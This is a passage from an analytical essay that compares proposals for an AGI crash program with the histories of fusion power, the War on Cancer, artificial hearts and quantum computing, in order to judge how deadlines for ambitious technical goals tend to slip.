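The best-known call for such a project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. The first of 32 recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under this recommendation, Congress would give the executive branch authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies. It would also have the defense secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which would give them top priority for scarce goods.

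The proposal covers money and supplies but has no target date or list of technical steps. Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, reported that the commission gave no specific investment strategy either. The commission defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain, but adds that they would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. These are two different goals that could be reached years apart. Compared with the programs above, the proposal has a customer and a rival but little else.

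Two years later, the idea has faded from the commission's agenda. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology but none on an American AGI project. The AI proposals described in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) concern security reviews of Chinese open-weight models and limits on chip exports.

In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). That November, the White House launched the Genesis Mission, which Wright's department leads. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes its aim as using AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. Genesis therefore has a deadline, but its goal is to apply AI to science, and it would be hard to tell when scientific productivity had doubled.

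The Genesis Mission's first year looks more like a research-grant program than a crash program. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 278 awards, the largest of which provides $60 million over three years to help build and run nuclear facilities. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the total at 297 projects by October and also announces $159 million for 12 larger ones, including a computer model of an experimental fusion machine. Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion in all. Even if they spent $5 billion in a single year, that would be less than 0.02% of GDP, about the same share as the nuclear bomber.

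The government's newest AI body, the Super Intelligence Force, isn't building AGI either. President Trump set it up in the fall of 2026, and it has 120 days to assess the technology's risks and opportunities and recommend a federal role, according to *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026).

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated for Epoch AI what a real crash program could buy. They supposed that the government would pool the country's private AI computing and spend the same share of GDP as the earlier programs did at their peaks. The Manhattan Project's 0.4% comes to about $122 billion a year today, and the 0.8% they used for Apollo, which counts all of NASA's spending, comes to $244 billion.

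They then multiplied the money by the computation each dollar buys. They assumed a budget of $244 billion a year for three years, with a fifth spent on things other than hardware, chips that improve by 30% a year, and a 100-day training run. This gives about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. A second method, based on projected sales of Nvidia chips, gives 3 × 10²⁹. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ is about 10,000 times the computation behind GPT-4, and they thought a national project could reach it by the end of 2027, roughly two years ahead of the existing trend. Using Apollo's own 0.4% instead of the figure for all of NASA halves the first method's result to about 6 × 10²⁸.

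The chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, so electricity didn't look like the main obstacle. Berg and Ho worried more about a war over Taiwan, which could cut off the supply of chips, and about the trial runs that engineers need before each big increase in scale. Those runs have to happen in sequence, so extra money does little to speed them up.

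No such project is publicly known to have begun by December 2026, so a program that needs three years of spending can no longer meet the 2027 date. The two-year gain was also in computation, and AGI would come two years sooner only if nothing else were delaying it. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling existing chips under one organization would by itself move the trend forward by about a year, and private companies were already buying the chips needed for the rest of the gain. No industry was spending at that rate on nuclear physics in 1942, which is why a government decision made so much difference to the date of the bomb, and why a similar decision would probably make less difference to the date of AGI.

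## Goals that ran into unfinished science: fusion power and the War on Cancer

By 1942 physicists could list the steps to an atomic bomb, and in 1961 NASA's engineers could list most of the steps to the Moon. Fusion researchers in 1951 and cancer researchers in 1971 couldn't make such a list, because they didn't yet understand what they were trying to control, but people still set deadlines for both fields.

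### Holding a hot gas

Fusion power is electricity from the kind of reaction that heats the Sun, in which light atomic nuclei join and release energy. The easiest version on Earth joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The US government began funding fusion research in 1951, according to *Status Of DOE’s Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983), a review by GAO, the auditing office of Congress. The United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb in 1952, and building a power plant seemed to be a matter of slowing the reaction down. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that somebody would find a way to control fusion within two decades.

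Fusion is difficult because nuclei repel each other and join only when they collide at great speed, which requires an extremely hot gas. GAO said the gas must simultaneously reach about 100 million degrees Celsius and a density of 300 trillion particles per cubic centimeter, and hold both for at least one second. Physicists multiply temperature, density and confinement time to get a single measure of progress, the triple product. Any solid wall holding the gas would cool it, but a gas this hot is a plasma, which consists of charged particles that magnetic fields can steer.

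Plasma is hard to confine. In many early machines a strong current ran through the plasma, and the current's magnetic field squeezed it into a thin column. If the column bent slightly, the field grew stronger on the inside of the bend and weaker on the outside, which bent the column further until it hit the wall, often within millionths of a second. Physicists call such runaway motions instabilities. When they suppressed one, they often found another in a hotter machine, and even a fairly stable plasma leaked heat through turbulence that nobody could calculate in advance.

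In January 1958 British scientists announced that ZETA, a large ring-shaped machine at Harwell in England, had probably achieved fusion. It was giving off neutrons, as fusing deuterium does, and the laboratory's director, John Cockcroft, said he was 90% certain that they came from a hot plasma. He thought a power plant might take about twenty years. In May the British withdrew the claim. Instabilities had created electric fields that accelerated a few nuclei into others, and these collisions, rather than the heating of the plasma, had produced the neutrons.

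Soviet physicists did better with the tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that stiffens the column with a strong extra magnetic field. They reported their best results in 1968, and British visitors confirmed them a year later. By then the forecasts had changed. Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* reprints part of a February 1968 article headed "Power within 30 years", in which the physicist David Rose said full-scale development could begin within five years. Fusion might reach the power grid 20 to 30 years after that, by 2003 at the latest.

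### Dates that came with a budget

*Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from ERDA, a forerunner of the US Department of Energy, was more careful. It set out five plans, which it called "logics", each with its own level of funding, and gave a rough date for a demonstration power plant in all of them except Logic I.

| Plan | Funding | Demonstration plant | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
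|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | An arbitrary level of research | Perhaps never | Not given |
| Logic II | Growing, but projects wait for money | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III | Ample within limits | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV | Money is a secondary concern | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V | All reasonable requests met immediately | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

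Except for the crash program, which cost extra, faster programs were cheaper because they paid staff for fewer years.

The U.S. Congress's *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* called for an engineering test machine by 1990 and a demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century". It declared that money, rather than technical barriers, limited progress, and it called for doubling the budget within seven years. Physics Today reported that year that the Energy Department had opposed an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious.

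The United States gave up the goal of a working fusion reactor by 2000 long before that date. By 1983 the fusion budget was 24% below the level in the Act, according to GAO, and the department had dropped both the test machine and the demonstration plant and planned to build one intermediate reactor instead. The oil crisis had passed, and the Department of Energy (1985) wrote that there was less urgency than when it had adopted the goal. In 1996 Congress cut the program's budget by 40% in one year and had it concentrate on plasma science, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*.

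### ITER, ignition and the start-ups

Much of the public effort moved to ITER, a giant tokamak that seven partners, including the European Union, the United States and China, are building in France. When they signed the agreement in 2006, they expected the first plasma in 2016. The project later moved that date to 2019 and then to 2025. In 2024 it proposed starting research in 2034, which would make the slippage ratio 2.8 (28 years instead of ten). This ratio overstates the latest delay, because ITER will now start with a more complete machine. The date for using deuterium and tritium moved by only four years, from 2035 to 2039.

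Europe's share of the cost has risen to an estimated €25.8 billion, according to EU auditors cited in Feore's *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global* (2026). Assembly is going better. Workers installed the sixth of the reactor vessel's nine sections almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), and the seventh in late November, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).

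ITER won't supply electricity even if it works. It should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain of ten. But turning heat into electricity loses about two-thirds of the energy, and the heating equipment wastes power too. *Fusion breeding and pure fusion development perceptions and misperceptions* (2022) estimates that a plant with ITER's performance would make about 170 megawatts of electricity and use about 150 of those to heat its own plasma.

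The best-known success came from a different method, used at the National Ignition Facility in California, where lasers heat the inside of a small metal can until X-rays crush a pellet of fuel. On December 5, 2022, the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the pellet released 3.15, the first time a controlled fusion reaction had released more energy than went into the target. However, the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid for that shot. According to *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (Rafelski and Steinmetz, 2026), a power plant would also have to fire more than once a second, which no laser of that size can do.

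Private firms now promise the earliest dates. *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports that fusion start-ups raised a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, but that no experiment has yet produced more electricity than its own facility uses. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) has raised $4 billion in total. Its tokamak, SPARC, is meant to be the first magnetic machine to release more fusion energy than it takes to heat the plasma. The company once aimed to have SPARC running in 2025, but an August 2026 post on its blog, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), said operation would start in the "coming months".

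Helion, another start-up, plans to sell electricity to Microsoft by 2028, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported in September that the firm was hedging on its timeline. Helion has missed a date before, having promised to reach breakeven by 2017. Manheimer, a skeptic who expects every start-up to fail, lists that promise in *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* (2024), along with one that Lockheed would build a small prototype within five years of 2014.

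### Was fusion late because it was short of money?

Many fusion researchers think a lack of money delayed fusion power, and they often point to the 1976 plan, which supports them up to a point. Fusion received $451 million in 1982, or a little over $300 million in 1978 dollars. For that year, Logic II, the plan for an early 21st-century reactor, called for $403 million, and Logic III, which aimed for 1998, called for $755 million. The United States was spending less than Logic II required and less than half of what Logic III required, so nobody can fairly say that the program failed despite having the money.

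But the plan's dates depended on physics as well as money, which people who cite the plan tend to leave out. With Logic III funding, the demonstration tokamak would have moved up to 1995 if results by 1979 were good, or back to 2005 if they were disappointing. ERDA gave no date for the case where the physics and the engineering both turned out poorly, and would instead have reassessed the tokamak in 1982.

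The machines that did get built are the best test of whether money explains fusion's shortfalls. Princeton's Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor was due to start in mid-1981 and started in December 1982. In 1983 the Energy Department hoped it would reach breakeven, producing as much fusion power as the plasma consumed, in 1986. Its best result, in 1994, was fusion power equal to about a quarter of the heating power. The European tokamak JET reached 63% in 1997, and Rafelski and Steinmetz note that no magnetic machine has beaten this since. The National Ignition Facility, which cost $3.5 billion, had a campaign to reach ignition by 2012. It got there ten years late because the pellets didn't implode as the computer models predicted. Tight budgets slowed the Princeton machine somewhat, but money doesn't explain these shortfalls very well.

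The field also needed things that money could not buy in 1976 because they had not been discovered. Physicists found that tokamak plasmas held their heat less well when heated harder. In 1982 a German team accidentally discovered a way of running the machine that roughly doubled the confinement time, and ITER's design relies on it. SPARC depends on magnets made from a class of superconductor discovered in 1986. A better-funded fusion program might have made the German discovery sooner, but it could hardly have commissioned the discovery of the superconductor.

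A fusion plant also needs to make its own tritium. Rafelski and Steinmetz calculate that a plant supplying a gigawatt of electricity would burn about 160 kilograms a year, while the laboratories they list hold less than 100 grams each. The plant would have to use its neutrons to turn lithium into tritium with very little waste, while also collecting their energy. They consider this harder than producing the reaction, although they favor rival approaches that avoid most of the neutrons. The argument that fusion was underfunded is strongest here, because more money in the 1980s could have paid for a great deal of work on tritium and wall materials.

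*History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* (2021) makes the much bolder claim that at least $30 billion a year from 1980 would probably have started a fusion revolution by the turn of the century. That would have been $600 billion over twenty years, roughly seven times the inflation-adjusted cost of ERDA's fastest plan. If fusion needed that much, the 1976 estimates were far too low and can't be evidence of what proper funding would have achieved.

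Lack of money is probably the main reason the United States had no demonstration plant in 2000. It is much less certain that a fully funded plant would have worked by then. The plan also complicates Levin and Maas's test for whether a field is ready for a crash program. ERDA could already divide the remaining work into 21 areas, but four of them were unsolved physics, and naming them didn't show how long they would take.

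### Forty-five forecasts

The old joke is that fusion is thirty years away and always will be. After sixty years in the field, Turchi (2022) revised it in *Fusion power's future*, writing that the promised reactor was always about as far in the future as the start of the research was in the past. A forecaster who knew only how long people had been trying might make roughly the same guess about the time remaining.

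In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tested the joke that fusion is always the same number of years away against 45 published statements from 1986 to 2022. They fitted one line to the forecasts for demonstration plants and another to those for commercial plants. With each passing year, the predicted time remaining fell by 0.25 years for demonstration plants and 0.43 years for commercial plants. It would have fallen by a full year if forecasters had been right on average, and not at all if the joke were exactly true.

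Neither slope is statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.21 and 0.17), so these straight lines don't refute the joke. For demonstration plants, the published figures imply a standard error of about 0.2, so a slope of minus one is well outside the plausible range. The expected date moved back by about three years for every four that passed.

Takeda and colleagues prefer a curve, which fits better. It shows researchers growing more pessimistic until the 2000s and more hopeful since, and it ends with a first plant 17.8 years away. They conclude that progress is accelerating, but the data are too rough to support that. Takeda and colleagues counted jokes as forecasts, including a book's stated aim "to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away", which they recorded as a prediction of 50 years. Some of the recent optimism also comes from start-ups that were raising money. The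 collection measures how hopeful people in the field were, and they were hopeful in the 1980s too.

Fusion power is an unresolved case in a reference class, because after 75 years nobody has reached the goal or abandoned it. Governments declared and funded the goal of generating electricity, which the 2022 ignition did not meet. A forecaster who counted ignition as meeting the goal would record a success after 71 years.

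### The War on Cancer

Cancer research did get its money. In 1970 Congress passed a resolution calling for the conquest of cancer by 1976, in time for the country's 200th birthday. President Nixon asked for an effort like those behind the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, and in December 1971 he signed the National Cancer Act, which set no date for a cure. The budget of the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the government's main cancer research agency, more than tripled in five years, from $233 million to about $760 million.

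Some biologists objected to the comparison with Apollo. Sol Spiegelman said that an all-out effort to cure cancer would be like trying to land on the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. In 1971 nobody knew what turned a normal cell into a cancerous one. Many researchers suspected viruses, and the NCI spent heavily on looking for them. The basic discovery came in 1976, the same year as the deadline for a cure, when Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues showed that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus had come from a normal chicken gene. In 1982 researchers first found a mutation in a human tumor that had turned a normal gene into a cancer-causing one.

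Later goals were easier to check. The usual measure is the age-adjusted death rate, the number of people per 100,000 who would die of cancer in a year if the population's mix of ages stayed the same. Without the adjustment, an aging country's cancer death rate could rise even if its medicine improved.

| Goal | Death rate it implied | Actual death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conquer cancer by 1976 (Congress, 1970) | Close to zero | About 200 in 1976 |
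| Halve the 1980 rate by 2000 (NCI, mid-1980s) | 104 | 200 in 2000, down from 208 |
| End suffering and death from cancer by 2015 (NCI, 2003) | Close to zero | 159 in 2015 |
| Halve the rate in 25 years (Cancer Moonshot, 2022) | About 71 in 2047 | About 142 in 2023 |

The Moonshot aims to halve the cancer death rate in 25 years, and its deadline has not yet passed. To meet the goal, the rate has to fall by about 2.7% a year. It has fallen by about 1.3% a year since its peak in 1991, and at that pace it would drop by only 28% in 25 years.

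### Losing the war, and then not losing it

In 1986 the statistician John Bailar and the epidemiologist Elaine Smith published *Progress against Cancer?* in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found that the age-adjusted cancer death rate had risen by almost 9% between 1962 and 1982. They concluded that the country was losing the war on cancer, that 35 years of work focused mostly on treatment had been "a qualified failure", and that research should shift toward prevention.

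The NCI and many cancer doctors objected that lung cancer accounted for the rise, and that smoking caused most lung cancer. Excluding lung cancer, the death rate had fallen. Deaths among younger patients were down, and patients were surviving longer after diagnosis. New treatments also take years to affect national death rates.

Bailar and Smith had chosen the death rate because survival figures can mislead. If doctors find a tumor two years earlier but the patient dies on the same day she would have anyway, her recorded survival is still two years longer. Leaving out lung cancer is also an odd way to judge the War on Cancer, since it killed more people than any other cancer. But the critics were right that a single total can hide real progress. In 1997, Bailar and Heather Gornik found that the 1994 death rate was still 6% above the 1970 rate.

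By then the rate had begun to fall. *Cancer Statistics, 2026*, the American Cancer Society's annual count, puts the decline from 1991 to 2023 at 34%, which amounts to about 4.8 million fewer deaths. Of patients diagnosed between 2015 and 2021, 70% survived at least five years, compared with about half of those diagnosed in the mid-1970s. The society still expected around 626,000 Americans to die of cancer in 2026.

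Much of the gain came from prevention, as Bailar and Smith had recommended. Katrina Goddard and colleagues at the NCI estimated in 2024 that prevention and screening accounted for eight in ten of the deaths avoided since 1975 from five common cancers, and that reduced smoking alone accounted for more than half. They left out leukemia and other cancers where the gains came mostly from treatment, so the share for all cancers would be lower. Politicians in 1971 had promised a cure, but the progress since then has come mostly from fewer people smoking, along with some earlier diagnoses and cures for particular diseases.

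### One name for many diseases

All cancers involve cells that multiply when they shouldn't, but they arise in different tissues and from different genetic faults. In chronic myeloid leukemia, two chromosomes swap pieces and create one abnormal protein. The drug imatinib, approved in 2001, blocks that protein, and most patients can now expect to live about as long as other people. But most tumors have many genetic faults, which vary from cell to cell, so a drug may kill nearly all the cells and leave a few resistant ones to grow back.

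As a result, successes against different cancers have been spread over decades. In the early 1960s childhood leukemia killed nearly everyone who had it. Donald Pinkel at St. Jude hospital in Memphis set out in 1962 to cure it, and about half the children he treated at the end of that decade became long-term survivors. The figure is now about 90%. In the 1970s doctors learned to cure most advanced testicular cancer with the drug cisplatin. A vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancer arrived in 2006. Pancreatic cancer still kills about 87% of patients within five years.

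For a forecaster, it is better to record whether the War on Cancer met its declared goals on time and, separately, how much of the promised change it delivered. The goal of curing cancer dates from 1971 and is still open. Calling it a success because survival has improved would mean changing the goal afterwards, while recording only a failure would leave out the one-third fall in the death rate. The NCI missed its goal for 2000, having delivered about 8% of the promised reduction by then, but it had delivered about 63% by 2023. The American Cancer Society also missed its own goal of halving the death rate between 1990 and 2015, but the rate fell by 26%, about half the intended reduction.

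These percentages probably overstate progress, because they count every point of the death rate as equally hard to remove, when the easier cancers tend to go first. They can also be calculated only when a goal includes a numerical target.

The other approach is to split the goal and give each disease its own entry. Pinkel's leukemia program would qualify as a declared goal that took about a decade. But the forecaster has to choose the diseases before looking at the results. If she starts from the cures, she'll include leukemia and testicular cancer but leave out pancreatic cancer. She'll then have a list of successes, the same flaw that makes Davidson's eleven examples unreliable. A dozen cancers also aren't a dozen independent cases, because research on them shares laboratories, funding and many discoveries.

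### What AGI has in common with each

Between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, the best triple product in fusion rose about ten-thousand-fold. The measurements were sound and the progress was real, but there is still no fusion power plant. AI test scores could mislead in the same way. Neither Astra's high score in research mathematics nor its low score on AutomationBench is much help in estimating how much work is left before AGI.

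Fusion forecasters had an easier job in one respect, because they have known since the 1950s what triple product a self-sustaining reaction needs, while AGI has no equivalent number. They still misjudged how hard it would be to reach that value and how much engineering would follow. On the other hand, AI systems are already useful and selling, though they are not yet general, whereas fusion machines never reached that stage. Spending on AI has also grown, while public fusion budgets in the United States shrank for decades.

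AGI, like cancer, may turn out to be many problems under one name. AI systems already do research mathematics and much of the programming in leading AI labs, but they do other office work badly. If each kind of work needs its own breakthrough, AI will learn to do them at many different times. The date of AGI under Davidson's definition will then depend on the slowest tasks, much as a cure for all cancers depends on curing hard ones like pancreatic cancer. LEAP's definition would allow an earlier date because it doesn't require AI to do every task.

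The parallel between AGI and cancer is weaker if one method improves everything at once. Imatinib does nothing for most cancers, whereas a larger and better-trained language model usually gets better at law, chemistry and programming together. Cancer research has had only a few broad advances, such as drugs that help the immune system attack tumors, and even those fail in many patients. How closely AGI resembles cancer depends on whether machines keep improving at the tasks they still do badly as they improve at the rest.

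## Goals deferred for decades: the total artificial heart and quantum computing

The total artificial heart once looked much easier than fusion power or a cure for cancer. The heart is a pump, engineers knew how to build pumps, and surgeons had used machines to do the heart's work during operations since 1953. In 1964 the US government began a program to build a permanent replacement. Its advisers thought the problems were "largely engineering in nature" and wanted to tackle them as NASA was tackling the Moon landing, according to the Institute of Medicine's *A Chronology of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute Artificial Heart*.

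*Artificial Hearts and Cardiac Assist Devices* gives the program's goal as testing a total artificial heart in a person by Valentine's Day 1970, while CBS News gives it as designing one by that year. In April 1969, ten months before the Valentine's Day deadline, the Houston surgeon Denton Cooley put an air-driven total artificial heart into a dying man. *With “Real Momentum,” Total Artificial Heart Technology Faces Defining Chapter* (Bagley, 2026) reports that the device pumped for 64 hours but destroyed so many red blood cells that the man's kidneys failed, and that he died 32 hours after receiving a donor heart.

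The program set out to build a heart that would fit entirely inside the body and permanently replace the natural one. After 62 years, nobody has a proven device of that kind, so the slippage ratio for that goal is already above 10. If the goal is instead taken to be a test in a person, the ratio is a little under 1.

### What kept failing

Blood clots when it touches almost anything except the living lining of a blood vessel, and the narrow gaps and valves in an artificial heart tear blood cells and clotting proteins. Drugs that prevent clots make patients bleed. Fuchs and Kadio argue in *Why Total Artificial Hearts Fail* (2026) that no dose can fix this, because the device causes both the clots and the bleeding.

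An artificial heart also needs power. Air hoses or cables that carry it through the skin let in bacteria, which form films that antibiotics can't clear. The program tried to avoid this with a nuclear power source. According to The Harvard Crimson, the program's head told reporters in 1972 that a nuclear-powered heart would be ready to consider for human trials by the end of the decade. The government stopped that research two years later.

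Artificial hearts also wear out. At 100 beats a minute, a heart beats more than 50 million times a year, and any membrane that flexes that often eventually breaks.

The most famous attempt came in 1982, when William DeVries implanted a Jarvik-7 in Barney Clark, who lived for 112 days attached to a machine the size of a refrigerator. Four more people received a Jarvik-7 as a permanent heart. They lived 620, 488, 229 and 11 days (Masarone, Gravino and colleagues, 2025, *The Total Artificial Heart*), and the man who lived longest had four strokes.

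AbioCor, which surgeons first implanted in 2001, got rid of the hoses by sending power through intact skin from one coil to another. Its trial enrolled 14 men who had no other treatment left. According to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) *Summary of Safety and Probable Benefit* (2006), they survived 4.5 months on average. None of the devices became infected, but nine of the 12 men who survived the operation had strokes. The man who lived longest died after 512 days, when a membrane in his device wore out. An advisory panel voted 7 to 6 that the evidence was inadequate, but the FDA approved AbioCor for a small group of patients. The manufacturer later withdrew it.

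Later designs addressed other weaknesses. The French company Carmat lined its Aeson heart with cow tissue, and in the first ten patients the clotting protein that other pumps damage stayed intact. European regulators approved it in 2020 to keep patients alive until a transplant. Carmat stopped implants in December 2021 after two deaths. *Trou d'air pour Carmat jusqu'en octobre*, in Le Quotidien du Médecin, links the deaths to quality defects. In 2025 the company ran out of money, and a French court approved its sale to a firm controlled by Carmat's chairman. CARMAT (2025) said the new owner would begin a study aimed at European approval for permanent use within two to three years.

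BiVACOR's heart has one moving part, a spinning disc that magnets hold in place so it touches nothing. Surgeons first implanted it in a person in July 2024. Five American patients used it for up to a month, and all left the hospital with donor hearts. An Australian lived with one for 105 days before his transplant, according to MTPConnect's *Advancing a Next-Generation Total Artificial Heart for Long-Term Use* (2026).

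Two later Australian patients died of bleeding in the brain. Bagley reports that an independent review blamed the management of their blood pressure and anti-clotting drugs, not the device. That finding matters more for judging BiVACOR's engineering than for judging how close a permanent heart is, since people who have one will probably need those drugs too. The FDA has allowed implants in 15 more patients, but none had received the device when Bagley wrote in March 2026. BiVACOR's *A heart being developed to outlast the body* gives a design target of more than 20 years.

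| Device | Clots and bleeding | Power | Wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarvik-7 and its successor SynCardia | Frequent strokes and bleeding | Two air hoses through the skin | Flexing membranes and valves |
| AbioCor | Strokes in 9 of 12 patients | Through intact skin | Membrane and bearing failures |
| Aeson | Better in early patients | Cable through the skin | Flexing membranes |
| BiVACOR | Too few patients to tell | Cable through the skin | No parts that touch |

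AbioCor solved the power problem and BiVACOR may have solved wear, but no single device has yet solved all three problems. After each advance, a forecaster could easily have thought the goal was closer than it was.

### Other treatments took over

Most people with a failing heart don't need the whole organ replaced. A left ventricular assist device, or LVAD, is a pump that helps the heart's main chamber and leaves the rest in place. A government task force called the LVAD a promising area of research in 1969. In 1988 the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute suspended funding for the total artificial heart, because LVADs were nearly ready for human trials and it couldn't afford both. The institute restored the money after Senators Orrin Hatch and Edward Kennedy pressed it to.

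Tens of thousands of people have since received LVADs, and some have lived with one for more than a decade. By comparison, about 2,100 people have received the SynCardia heart, which the FDA approved in 2004 as a bridge to transplant. It does that job fairly well. In its main trial, 79% of recipients survived to a transplant, against 46% of a comparison group. But a pooled analysis of 299 patients that Masarone and colleagues cite found only 42% alive after a year.

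Surgeons can use two LVADs when both sides of the heart fail. *Anatomic implantation technique for biventricular support with dual ventricular assist devices* (Jimenez Contreras, Bilgili and colleagues, 2026) describes 45 such operations, including one on a patient who lived with the pumps for more than three years.

These treatments reduced the need for a total artificial heart but did not end it. Each year, American surgeons transplant about 4,600 hearts, while heart failure kills more than 450,000 Americans. But the patients who were easiest to help received LVADs, so total artificial hearts went mostly to people already close to death. This partly explains the recipients' poor survival.

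### Why a quantum computer needs so many parts

In 1981 the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that ordinary computers are bad at simulating atoms, because the information needed to describe a group of quantum particles roughly doubles with each one added. He suggested building a computer out of quantum parts. Its basic unit, the qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Measuring a qubit gives only a 0 or a 1, so a quantum algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel out before the measurement.

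In 1994 Peter Shor found an algorithm that lets a quantum computer factor large numbers quickly. This gave governments a reason to care about quantum computing, because the widely used RSA encryption system is secure only if nobody can do that. The algorithm works by finding the period of a repeating sequence. To factor 15, for example, it can use the remainders when powers of 7 are divided by 15. They run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 7², or 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5. For a number 2,048 bits long, finding the period is hopeless on an ordinary computer, but a quantum computer can do it by making the possible periods interfere with each other.

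Physical qubits are too noisy for long computations. A good one makes an error about once in a thousand operations, while breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key takes billions of operations. Engineers can't keep spare copies, because quantum mechanics forbids copying a qubit in an unknown state. In 1995 Shor showed how to spread one qubit's information over several others and check whether they agree without reading the information itself. The group then acts as a single, more reliable qubit, called a logical qubit.

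Within a few years several groups proved the threshold theorem. If the physical error rate is below a certain threshold, adding physical qubits can make a logical qubit as reliable as anyone likes. Above the threshold, extra qubits add errors faster than error correction removes them.

The standard method, the surface code, arranges the qubits in a square grid. A grid of size d needs 2d² − 1 physical qubits for each logical one. Below the threshold, each step up in size (3, 5, 7 and so on) divides the error rate by the same factor. If that factor is 10 and the error rate is one in a thousand at size 3, reaching one in a trillion takes a grid of size 21, or 881 physical qubits.

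In December 2024 Google published the first clear demonstration of this on a surface-code memory. On its Willow chip, each step in code size from 3 to 7 cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14, and the largest logical qubit outlasted the best physical qubit on the chip. The demonstration came about 27 years after the theorem, and the memory only stored information without computing anything. At Willow's rate of improvement, an error rate of one in a million would require 1,457 physical qubits per logical qubit, and one in a trillion would require almost 8,000. In tests with a simpler code, Google's team also found bursts of errors about once an hour, which would ruin a computation that runs for days.

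### A target that moved closer

Quantum computing researchers have a target that keeps getting easier, unlike fusion researchers, whose physical target has stayed roughly the same since the 1950s. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) puts the number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 at about a billion in 2010 and a million in 2025.

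Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that doing this would take 20 million qubits. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, cut that number by a factor of more than 20 while assuming the same hardware, though the computation would take days instead of hours. He used approximate arithmetic, which keeps only a few digits at a time, and packed idle logical qubits more tightly.

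The estimates fell again in 2026, this time partly because new papers assumed different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) uses codes that store many logical qubits in one block, but these need connections between qubits that aren't neighbors. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) relies on qubits that almost never flip between 0 and 1, which leaves only one other kind of error to correct.

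| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Time | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 0.1% error rate, neighbors connected |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
| Webster and colleagues, 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | Longer connections |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | About 100 years between bit flips |

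*Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) goes lower still, as its title indicates.

These estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. Pappalardo and colleagues assume that a cat qubit goes 100 years between flips, but nobody has measured one that comes close. If the time is only an hour, their estimate rises to about 45,000 qubits. On slower hardware with error rates typical of neutral atoms, Webster and colleagues' design would need 9.5 million qubits to finish in a month. Both teams work for companies that would benefit from a low estimate.

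Even so, the change is large. Google's best chip had 53 working qubits in 2019, when the estimate was 20 million, so the gap was a factor of almost 400,000. Willow has 105, and if the right figure is now 100,000, the gap is a factor of about 950. Nearly all of that improvement came from the estimate, since the number of qubits on the chip only doubled. (Willow also lacks the longer connections that the lower estimate requires.)

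### What the companies promised

In 2020 IBM promised chips with 127 qubits in 2021, 433 in 2022 and more than 1,000 in 2023, and it delivered all three on time. But the goal isn't just to have many noisy qubits, and IBM then turned to smaller chips with fewer errors. It now promises 200 logical qubits in 2029 and 2,000 in 2033. Pappalardo and colleagues' method needs 1,433 logical qubits to break RSA-2048, so even if IBM keeps to its schedule, its 2029 machine will have too few.

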